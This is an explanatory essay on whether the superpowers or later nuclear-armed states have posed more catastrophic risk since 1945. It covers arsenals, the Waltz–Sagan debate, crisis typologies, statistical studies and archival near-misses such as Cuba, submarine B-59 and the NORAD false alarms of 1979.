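# Superpowers, new nuclear states and the sources of catastrophic risk since 1945

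## Nuclear powers old and new, and how catastrophic risk is measured

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a single one can destroy a city. The United States built the first and dropped two on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used one in war since. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands, and the world's total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. Eight other states have built much smaller arsenals, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons.

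Governments have mostly treated the big arsenals and the newcomers as separate problems. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own forces, while under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. An article on the history site Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". France and China declined to join, as did several states with active weapons programmes, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. On the whole, analysts at the time were too pessimistic about whether the spread could be contained. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts some 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and only ten that acquired weapons they could deliver.

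Nuclear weapons have not caused a catastrophe since 1945, so counting cases cannot show whether one was more likely to come from the two superpowers or from the states that armed later. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study requested by the US Congress, stresses how little direct evidence exists. That evidence consists of the two bombings of 1945, which reveal only a limited amount about a war with modern weapons. All other evidence has to come from theory, archives, close calls, models and expert judgment.

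People who study AI ask the question because they face a similar choice between watching the few firms and states that build the most capable models and stopping those models from spreading to many others. A clear answer from the nuclear record would be some evidence, perhaps weak, about which to prioritize.

### Who armed, and when

"Superpower" means the United States and the Soviet Union, with Russia as the Soviet Union's successor. A "proliferator" is a state that acquired nuclear weapons, or tried to, after the first powers had them. The main cases are India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, South Africa, Libya and Iran, though the last two never got a weapon. Iran's programme is still in dispute. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 Iran had not let international inspectors back into any of the nuclear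 sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

The warhead figures below are estimates for the start of 2026 from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists updates over time. "Usable" warheads are those held by the military. The total also includes retired warheads that await dismantling.

| State | First test or weapon | Usable warheads | Total |
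|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| Israel | about 1967, no declared test | 90 | 90 |
| India | 1974 test, weapons tests in 1998 | 190 | 190 |
| South Africa | about 1979, dismantled by 1991 | 0 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 1998 tests, capability some years earlier | 170 | 170 |
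| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| World | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Russia and the United States own about 86 percent of the total. Some of the other figures are uncertain. Israel has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, and the figure of 90 relies on how many aircraft and missiles it has to carry them. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads and has perhaps assembled 60. Even the Russian and American figures have become harder to check. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that the official declarations of deployed weapons ended when New START, the last treaty limiting the two big arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

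Britain and France fit neither class well. They built nuclear weapons early, kept their arsenals small, and belong to NATO, the American-led alliance. A nuclear war involving either would most likely be a war between NATO and Russia, so it often makes more sense to group the risks by rival pair, meaning two states or alliances whose conflict could lead to nuclear use. Examples are Russia and NATO, and India and Pakistan.

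### Likelihood, harm and time

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a hazard, the chance of a bad event, or the damage it would do. The National Academies break risk into four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. The central calculation is likelihood multiplied by harm, so a war that is a tenth as likely as another but a hundred times as deadly carries ten times the risk.

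Several expert surveys define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. A simple count of catastrophes gives equal weight to a war that kills 20 million people and one that kills two billion. Expected deaths, the probability of a war multiplied by the deaths it would cause, account for that difference in scale. The proliferators could therefore be the more likely source of a catastrophe even if the superpowers account for most of the expected deaths. Anyone comparing the risk from the two groups should say which measure they are using.

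The size of an arsenal limits the harm it can do. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes four scenarios for researchers to model: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a mid-sized exchange with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation. The table shows which states have enough warheads for each. Countries other than the United States and Russia have 1,645 usable warheads in total, so a 2,000-warhead war would have to involve at least one superpower. According to the report, states would more plausibly use around half of their stocks than all of them. India and Pakistan have 360 warheads between them, and half of that is close to the number in the regional scenario. Warhead counts are a crude guide to harm because yield and targets also matter. For example, 150 explosions over crowded cities would do far more harm than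 150 over missile silos.

Some rival pairs have been dangerous for longer than others, so a newer pair can be just as dangerous per year as an older one and still have contributed much less to the total risk so far. Forecasters often restate a probability as a constant yearly chance, called an annualised probability, so that they can compare estimates made over different periods. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives the standard formula. If wars occur at a constant yearly rate λ, the probability of at least one in *t* years is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). At a rate of 0.01, that is about 1 percent in a year, 9.5 percent in a decade and 63 percent in a century. If, for illustration, this rate applied both to the superpowers since 1949 and to India and Pakistan since their tests of 1998, the chance of at least one war by 2026 would be 54 percent for the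 superpowers and 24 percent for India and Pakistan.

In reality the rate rises in a crisis and falls when tension eases, and nobody observes it directly. The harm from a nuclear war is only slightly better known. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes both likelihood and consequences as highly uncertain.

### How a state adds to the danger

A state can add to nuclear risk by using its own weapons, drawing larger powers into its war, or passing on its technology. Most public worry about new nuclear states is about their own weapons. The size of a state's arsenal limits the harm it can do with them, and for North Korea that limit is about 60 warheads.

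That ceiling no longer applies when an alliance draws a superpower into a small state's war, because the superpower's arsenal can then be used. The state that starts the war need not have nuclear weapons itself. The Korean War of 1950–53 was mainly a fight between North and South Korea, neither of which had a bomb, but Baum and colleagues note that the nuclear-armed United States and Soviet Union both played roles in it. The National Academies call a war "catalytic" when a state uses nuclear weapons because it, or an ally it has firmly promised to defend, faces an existential threat from non-nuclear weapons. Their committee expects the possibility of such a war to grow if more states acquire nuclear weapons while others continue to rely on an ally's protection.

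Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, assembled a data set of sensitive nuclear transfers to study why governments help others develop nuclear weapons. One reason is that a new nuclear state threatens some countries more than others, so a supplier may gain if the recipient constrains a common enemy. *Spreading Temptation*, which examines more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, finds that even civilian help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, made recipients more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually get them.

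States that supply nuclear technology share responsibility for the risks of proliferation. *Spreading Temptation* addresses its warning to major suppliers such as the United States. The Soviet Union helped China's programme in the 1950s, before the two fell out, and China later helped Pakistan's. If Pakistan had fought a nuclear war, China and the Soviet Union would have shared some of the responsibility, but a tally that attributed the whole war to each contributor would count the same deaths several times. A fair comparison has to count each war once and treat the technology transfers as part of the explanation for why the war was possible.

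### Where the two classes blur

Every nuclear power except the first was once a newcomer, and in 1945 the proliferation problem was the Soviet Union. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes that officials on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, were worried about a nuclear-armed Soviet Union before the war ended. They tried to secure the rights to all the significant known uranium deposits in the world.

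China's status has changed even more. In 1963 and 1964 it was the newcomer that Washington feared most. American officials discussed attacking its nuclear sites and considered involving the Soviet Union. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the next month. By 2026, Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* described the leaders of the United States, China and Russia as heading the world's three biggest nuclear powers.

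China is not yet a superpower by number of warheads. The SIPRI and Federation figures give it about 620, while *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number in July at roughly 600, with more in production. Either figure is about a sixth of the usable American stockpile. China has consistently refused three-way talks on arms reduction on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either country. It is sensible to count China as a proliferator in 1964 and as a major power now, though the date of the switch is arbitrary.

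Korea is hard to classify for a different reason. The United States has a treaty commitment to defend South Korea, and North Korea has defence treaties with China and Russia. A second Korean war would almost certainly involve an American army from its first days, and quite possibly American nuclear weapons. One could attribute the risk to North Korea, since the nuclear danger on the peninsula would be much smaller if it had never built nuclear weapons. One could also attribute it to the United States, whose warheads might well kill the most people. Sorting by rival pair at least shows that the case is mixed, but it does not settle which country the risk should be attributed to. A conclusion about "superpowers versus newcomers" is fragile if it depends on which group is assigned the deaths from a Korean war.

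### Deterrence, alert levels and how a war might start

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so terrible that the attack would not be worth it. The Cold War arsenals grew so large mainly because each side wanted enough weapons to make the other afraid to strike first.

The threat of retaliation works only if the weapons survive an attack. A second-strike force could absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still hit back. Missiles on submarines at sea are the usual example, because an attacker cannot easily find them. A state without such a force may want to fire its weapons if it thinks an attack is coming, before it loses them. China seems to be trying to escape that position with its newer submarines, its silos and the early-warning system it is developing.

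Another way to protect missiles is to be able to launch them fast. Kristensen and Korda estimate that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, ready for use at short notice. Nearly all are Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. High alert makes launch on warning possible, meaning that a government fires when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any warhead has landed. Baum and colleagues describe a trade-off: readiness is supposed to make a deliberate attack less likely by strengthening deterrence, but it also makes a mistaken launch more likely. The safest alert level depends on the relative size of those two probabilities, and nobody has measured either.

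Accounts of nuclear danger use "accidental", "inadvertent" and "deliberate" loosely, sometimes as if the first two were synonyms. It helps to keep them apart:

- Accidental use follows from a mishap, such as a technical fault that sets off or launches a weapon when nobody has decided to use one.
- Inadvertent nuclear war begins when a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and fires what it takes to be a reply. The leaders do decide to launch, on false information.
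- Deliberate use is a first strike by leaders who know that they are striking first, whether to disarm a rival, to get in ahead of an attack they expect, or to avoid losing a conventional war.

The National Academies add unauthorised war, where a subordinate uses a weapon without the leadership's direction. The government would see this as an accident, even though the person who fired acted deliberately. A single crisis can also raise the risk of several of these kinds of war at once. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American invasion of Cuba might have provoked a deliberate nuclear strike, and in the same weeks American warning staff mistook a satellite for a missile heading for Florida.

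Old and new nuclear states are not equally exposed to these routes to war. A false radar warning can start a war only where a government has sensors to produce the warning and missiles ready to launch, which describes Russia and the United States far better than any other state. Pakistan appears to keep all its warheads in storage, separate from its missiles, and India nearly all. This protects them against a hasty launch in peacetime, but less so in a war, when they might bring the warheads out or when one side might mistake a conventional strike on a storage site for the start of a nuclear attack. The difference in readiness may also be shrinking, as Kristensen and Korda think it possible that India and China have begun to put warheads on high alert occasionally.

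## Theories of why large or new arsenals are dangerous, and their statistical tests

Political scientists have argued since the early 1980s about whether new nuclear states will be as cautious as the old ones. Kenneth Waltz expected them to be, and Scott Sagan did not. Both also had views on the superpowers, which matter equally here.

### Waltz: small arsenals deter too

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that a government can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks it will probably win, because it expects to survive a defeat. Against a nuclear opponent, even a small chance of retaliation puts several of its cities at risk. It would have to be sure of destroying every weapon, which no general can promise. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command was confident of destroying 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest.

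If that is right, a poor state does not need many weapons. Waltz thought ten real ones and ten dummies might be enough. He set three conditions for a deterrent force: part of it must appear able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be safe from accidental or unauthorised use. He believed new nuclear states would meet these conditions because they had every incentive to.

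In reply to the usual worries, Waltz argued that nuclear weapons had made the Soviet Union and China more careful with each other, even though they were bitter enemies with a long shared border. He also argued that rulers with a reputation for recklessness, such as Libya's Muammar Qaddafi, backed off when their hold on power was at stake. Even so, he wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, so that states had time to learn to live with them.

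He argued that "the biggest international dangers come from the strongest states". Two small nuclear powers might destroy each other, but he expected Washington and Moscow to stay out, so he thought the added danger to the rest of the world was small. He also suspected that weak states were less likely than strong ones to use nuclear weapons first. NATO planned to do so if its conventional defences failed.

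Waltz cited China as a state with no inclination to join a nuclear arms race, but China is now expanding its arsenal. He also assumed that the superpowers would stay out of other countries' nuclear wars, which is least plausible where a superpower has promised to defend one side, as in Korea.

### Sagan: organisations make mistakes

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Waltz, Sagan (2003) objects that Waltz treats a state as a single rational actor. In practice, military organisations look after the weapons. They follow routines, protect their budgets and learn mainly from failure, so their actions may not serve the country's interests.

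Sagan looks first at the United States, reasoning that any problems found under its strong civilian control should be worse elsewhere. He finds that senior American officers still favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, after civilian leaders had ruled it out. The US Navy's leaders resisted building missile submarines, which became the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy. The Soviet Navy sent unencrypted messages through an undersea cable and gave away the cable's location with a sign telling fishermen not to anchor there. American submariners tapped the cable and learned where the Soviet missile submarines were going.

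He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain accidents. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems with two features. One is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. The other is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another so fast that there is little time to catch an error. Extra safety devices can increase the danger by adding complexity. For example, the United States kept a bomber circling above its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could check whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. The bombers on this mission carried thermonuclear weapons, and in January 1968 one crashed near the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have falsely confirmed to the Americans that an attack had begun.

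Sagan gives five reasons why new nuclear states should have more accidents than the old ones:

- They may lack the money and expertise for safe designs.
- Many develop their weapons in secret, with little outside scrutiny and no full-scale tests.
- Their enemies are often next door, which leaves them very little time to check a warning.
- Their leaders may let field commanders decide when to fire, in case an attack kills the leadership.
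- Coups and unrest are more likely.

Iraq illustrates the fourth. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, Saddam Hussein authorised officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear attack had hit Baghdad. An American air strike then blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it was nuclear.

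All five reasons are about new nuclear states, but Perrow's two features fit the superpowers much better. A few dozen bombs stored apart from their missiles make a fairly simple system with a lot of slack. The American and Russian systems have thousands of warheads, with sensors and communications built to allow a launch within minutes. Sagan accepts this, and wants the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with small forces and warheads stored separately. He also expects the new states' safety problems to stay mostly dormant until those states deploy assembled weapons. On his theory, the worst case would be an inexperienced state with a large force on high alert, a combination that India and Pakistan have so far mostly avoided.

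The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not settle the debate between Waltz and Sagan. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls it an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. But Sagan's claim is also hard to refute, because he expects accidents to become likely over time without saying how much time. A long period without nuclear war is therefore only weak evidence against him.

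### Brinkmanship

Leaders could also start a nuclear war without meaning to, even if their organisations worked perfectly. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat to start a war that would destroy both sides is hard to believe. A leader can more credibly do something that makes such a war a little more likely, such as imposing a blockade or putting forces on alert. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The opponent then has to decide whether the dispute is worth the shared risk, and the side willing to run more risk tends to win.

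A leader who thinks a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as losing a dispute should accept a risk of war of up to 1 percent and back down beyond it. An opponent who thinks war would be only 50 times as bad would accept up to 2 percent, and should prevail. Using the risk of war to win a dispute works only if the risk is real, and small risks accumulate over repeated crises.

This is hard to reconcile with Waltz's optimism. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear competition, points out that war becomes more likely if both sides take risks at once, whereas mutual vulnerability is supposed to make them cautious. One of the four books, by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, also challenges Waltz's faith in small arsenals. A force that might not survive a first strike can discourage an attack in peacetime, but it becomes a prime target once a war has started. Lieber and Press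 apply this to the Soviet arsenal of the 1950s, and it seems to apply to North Korea's today.

### The stability-instability paradox

If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, a conventional war between them may look safer. Glenn Snyder argued during the Cold War that stability at the nuclear level tends to produce instability at lower levels of violence, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. Arms control that protects each side's arsenal from a first strike might therefore lead to more conventional fighting, some of which could escalate.

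The evidence for the paradox is mixed. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. The model shows that the logic is coherent, but not how often leaders follow it. In 2021 Goldsmith and a co-author tested the idea on three pairs of countries (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States). They used synthetic control, which builds a comparison case from a weighted mix of real ones, to estimate how much conflict each pair would have had without nuclear weapons. They found only limited support for the idea.

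The effect may appear mainly in wars fought through third parties. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) add a measure of indirect conflict to the existing data and find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. This fits the superpowers' habit of backing opposite sides in other countries' wars.

### Four kinds of crisis

These theories may describe different crises, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort nuclear crises by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. An incentive exists if leaders see an advantage in first use and either one side's arsenal is vulnerable or a state plans to use nuclear weapons early to make up for a weak army. Control depends on the chain of command,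 communication, whether each side knows what the other will not tolerate, and whether conventional fighting is likely to involve nuclear forces.

| Type of crisis | Incentive to use weapons first | Leaders' control | Risk of nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Low | High | Lowest | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | High | High | Moderate, by deliberate choice | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
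| Brinkmanship | Low | Low | Moderate, by loss of control | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | High | Low | Highest, by either route | A US–North Korean crisis |

Doklam, a border standoff, was the safest of the four because China and India had both pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and kept them far from the dispute. At Kargil, Pakistan's plans called for first use against an Indian advance, but India knew which line it must not cross and stayed behind it. Bell and Macdonald think neither superpower had much to gain from striking first over Cuba, and that the danger came from poor communication and from officers who could have used nuclear weapons without asking permission. A war with North Korea would combine a vulnerable arsenal, unclear limits and few ways for the two sides to communicate.

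The categories do not separate superpowers from new nuclear states. The safest crisis in the table was between China and India, both proliferators, while the most dangerous involves a superpower and a new nuclear state. North Korea's incentive to fire early also comes largely from American strength.

Brendan Green and Austin Long dispute the Cuban classification in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, an exchange with Bell and Macdonald. They argue that the United States did have a military incentive to strike first, and cite a plan for a surprise bomber attack that two American officials sketched in 1961. One of the officials, Carl Kaysen, later recalled that the Soviet Union then had only a handful of working long-range missiles and kept its bombers at low readiness. Also in 1961, President Kennedy told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the advantage of striking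 first was very great.

Bell and Macdonald reply that Kaysen's plan may have had little effect on operations, and that Kennedy was more sceptical during the crisis. They add that even after a successful first strike, the United States would probably have lost a number of cities. Much of the disagreement is over how lopsided two arsenals must be before a first strike becomes tempting, which cannot be settled from the documents. If Green and Long are right, the Cuban crisis belongs in the most dangerous category, and the Soviet Union of 1962 looks more like North Korea than like an equal of the United States.

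Green and Long agree with Bell and Macdonald that an average across all crises is hard to interpret if the crises differ in kind.

### What the statistics can show

Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley (2007) compared international crises by how many of the states involved had nuclear weapons. They found that crises with nuclear-armed participants were more likely to end without violence, and that war became less likely as the number of such participants rose. This supports Waltz, at least for the crises they studied.

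Michael Horowitz (2009) used records of military disputes to test whether the length of time a state has owned nuclear weapons affects its disputes. Disputes involving recent owners were more likely to draw a military response, and the difference faded as the owners gained experience. If this pattern holds, each new nuclear state brings a risky early period that a simple comparison of states with and without nuclear weapons would miss.

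Other researchers compared pairs of states year by year. Robert Rauchhaus's 2009 study implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs, an absurdly large effect. Bell and Nicholas Miller re-ran the analysis in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and traced the number to a computational error. With better methods, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Where only one side had nuclear weapons, they found more low-level conflict but not more war. They think this is because states expand their interests after getting the bomb.

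That last result is also in doubt. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, objects that Bell and Miller pooled every pair of states in the world in one regression. Most pairs have nothing to fight about, so the comparison partly measures how nuclear states differ from other states. When Suh allowed for such differences, the emboldening effect became much less robust.

A related problem is that states often seek nuclear weapons because they already have dangerous enemies. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, describe the path to the bomb as often violent. A study that starts counting when a state gets its first weapon leaves out this earlier conflict. If a study finds more conflict afterwards, the old rivalry may be the cause.

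The main limit on these tests is the small number of cases. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, but most of those, such as Britain and France, have no reason to fight. Six that do are the United States with the Soviet Union or Russia since 1949, each of those two with China since 1964, India with Pakistan and with China since 1998, and the United States with North Korea since 2006. Together they have about 277 years of rivalry by 2026 and, if Kargil counts, one war. Assuming, for simplicity, that every pair has the same constant rate of war, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one war per pair in 11,000 years to one in 50. The low end would mean that nuclear weapons had nearly eliminated war between rivals, while the high end would give a pair about a 75 percent chance of fighting within 70 years. A finding of "not significantly less likely" therefore does not show that nuclear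 weapons have no effect. These estimates cover only conventional war, because no two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war.

### Has the alarm been overstated?

The historian Francis Gavin thinks Americans have repeatedly exaggerated the danger from new nuclear states. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) lists failed forecasts, including that dozens of states would rush to build the bomb and that terrorists would carry out nuclear attacks. His best example is China. Under Mao Zedong, it had fought American troops in Korea and attacked India, and Mao talked of prevailing in a nuclear war. Gavin considers it far more of a "rogue" than Iraq, Iran or North Korea. Yet China remained deterred, built few weapons for decades and soon became an American partner. Gavin thinks Washington also opposed the spread of nuclear weapons because even a weak state's bomb limits what the United States can do.

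The best answer is that alarm about new nuclear states led to policies that may have helped prevent the predicted dangers. After China's first test in 1964, a committee under the former defence official Roswell Gilpatric advised President Johnson to make stopping the spread a much higher priority. Johnson did, and the change helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard not to build a bomb. Gavin concedes that such policies may have prevented a disaster, and that this is hard to prove either way. He also accepts that the superpowers' own crises were often more dangerous than people had thought.

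This answer is a better defence of the fear that many states would arm than of the fear that new owners would be reckless. China's record supports both sides on recklessness. Mao was deterred, as Waltz would expect. But in October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the head of the nuclear programme had a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. According to Sagan, he knew the risks and wanted a public success to protect the programme from radicals at home.

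## Archive evidence on American and Soviet near-misses

Most of what historians know about the superpowers' closest calls came out after the Cold War, when American agencies declassified their files and Soviet officers began to talk. American papers on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 give times to the minute, but most Soviet military and KGB files are still closed. For the Soviet side, historians therefore depend on memoirs, interviews given long afterwards and the papers of Moscow's East European allies. Historians usually disagree about how close each event came to nuclear use, and the Soviet cases are the hardest to judge.

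### Threats made on purpose

Leaders created some of the danger deliberately. In November 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, President Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to find out what Truman meant. In April 1951, Truman transferred nine atomic bombs from civilian to Air Force custody and sent bombers to the Pacific in case the war spread.

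China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954–55 and again in 1958. In March 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. In 1958 his military chiefs planned nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields if a conventional defence of the islands failed, but Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned him that an attack on China would count as an attack on the Soviet Union, but he did so only after China had offered talks.

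West Berlin, a Western enclave inside communist East Germany, was too exposed for its small garrison to hold. In October 1961 President Kennedy approved a four-stage plan for responding if the Soviet Union cut off access to the city. The plan began with small probes along the roads and ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Within a week, American and Soviet tanks were facing each other at a Berlin checkpoint.

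President Nixon put American forces on alert in October 1969, although there was no immediate crisis. He wanted Soviet leaders to think he might do something reckless unless they helped him end the Vietnam War. For more than two weeks, American forces raised their readiness in ways that Soviet intelligence would notice, and B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. Most of Nixon's commanders did not know the purpose of the alert, and no clear Soviet concession followed.

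The documents on these episodes are good evidence of what leaders planned but weaker evidence of what they would have done, since any of the four presidents may have been bluffing. But all four disputes were over places far from the United States that had no nuclear weapons of their own. The superpowers repeatedly risked nuclear war over allies without nuclear weapons, though Waltz may be right that they would keep out of wars between small nuclear states.

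### Cuba, October 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. American spy planes photographed them in mid-October, and on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade while his forces prepared for air strikes and an invasion. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, went to the alert level one step short of war and kept dozens of nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times.

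Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war had seemed between one in three and even. This figure comes from Sorensen's memory of the conversation, and Kennedy did not say what kind of war he meant, though people often quote it as a probability of nuclear war. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the risk of escalation to nuclear weapons might have been as large as one in 100. The two men had seen much the same evidence, so the difference between their figures is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

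During the Cuban missile crisis, American planners did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Moscow had told its commander not to fire them without permission, but it probably had no technical means of stopping him. An invasion would therefore have been much more dangerous than the planners thought.

On 27 October 1962, the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet air defence officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The next morning, radar operators gave a false warning of a missile heading for Florida when a satellite appeared while they were running a test tape of an attack from Cuba.

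Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

British forces were on alert too. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted no visible mobilisation, but on 27 October the Royal Air Force raised the readiness of its nuclear bombers. Crews in eastern England prepared nearly all of Britain's 60 Thor missiles, which only a British and an American officer acting together could launch. Britain's small arsenal would have been part of a superpower war almost from the start.

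### Submarine B-59

Also on 27 October, a Soviet submarine captain may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Four diesel submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, had left northern Russia on 1 October. The US Navy did not know about these weapons when it hunted the submarines and dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface. In the popular version, Captain Valentin Savitsky of B-59 ordered a nuclear attack and a single officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused his consent.

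The dramatic version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In his account, which Mozgovoi (2002) published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky lost his temper underwater and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the historian Svetlana Savranskaya a different story in 2012, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when Savitsky climbed into the conning tower and met searchlights and cannon fire from low-flying aircraft. He thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and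 his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Unlike Orlov and Ketov, Arkhipov witnessed the exchange on the tower. He spoke about it publicly only once, in a 1997 talk available in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He described Savitsky as blinded and shocked, and said that a commander in that position might have dived by instinct and then assumed he was at war. But he did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or his own part in calming Savitsky. His silence is weak evidence that neither happened, because the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years and left it out of their report to Moscow.

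Savranskaya's research casts doubt on the vote between officers, but the episode still looks dangerous. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment may have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes more than once. Most likely, Savitsky believed for a few minutes that he was under attack and wanted the weapon ready, and several steps still remained before a launch. If he had fired, he would have hit American warships, and Kennedy would have had to choose how to respond.

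### False alarms at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, watches for missile attacks on North America. It uses satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars that track the missile, so that each can check the other. When the data are ambiguous, duty officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command posts hold a telephone conference. A more serious case leads to a second conference with senior commanders, and a third would bring in the president. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), found in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the third kind had never taken place.

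American planners were then making a faster reply possible. The idea dates to the 1960s, when Strategic Air Command (SAC) feared that Soviet submarines could hit its missile silos before it could launch the missiles, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2019). A 1975 study by the RAND think tank estimated that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to fire them. Planners under Presidents Carter and Reagan added launch on warning and launch under attack (firing while enemy warheads are arriving) to the nuclear war plan.

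At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon rang William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning radar had misidentified part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit as a missile from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

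Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained in a memo to Carter that a simulated attack had got into the live warning display. The memo survives in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House papers. Within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the screen. They judged the warning false in under six minutes. By then the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, and NORAD had sent up ten fighters.

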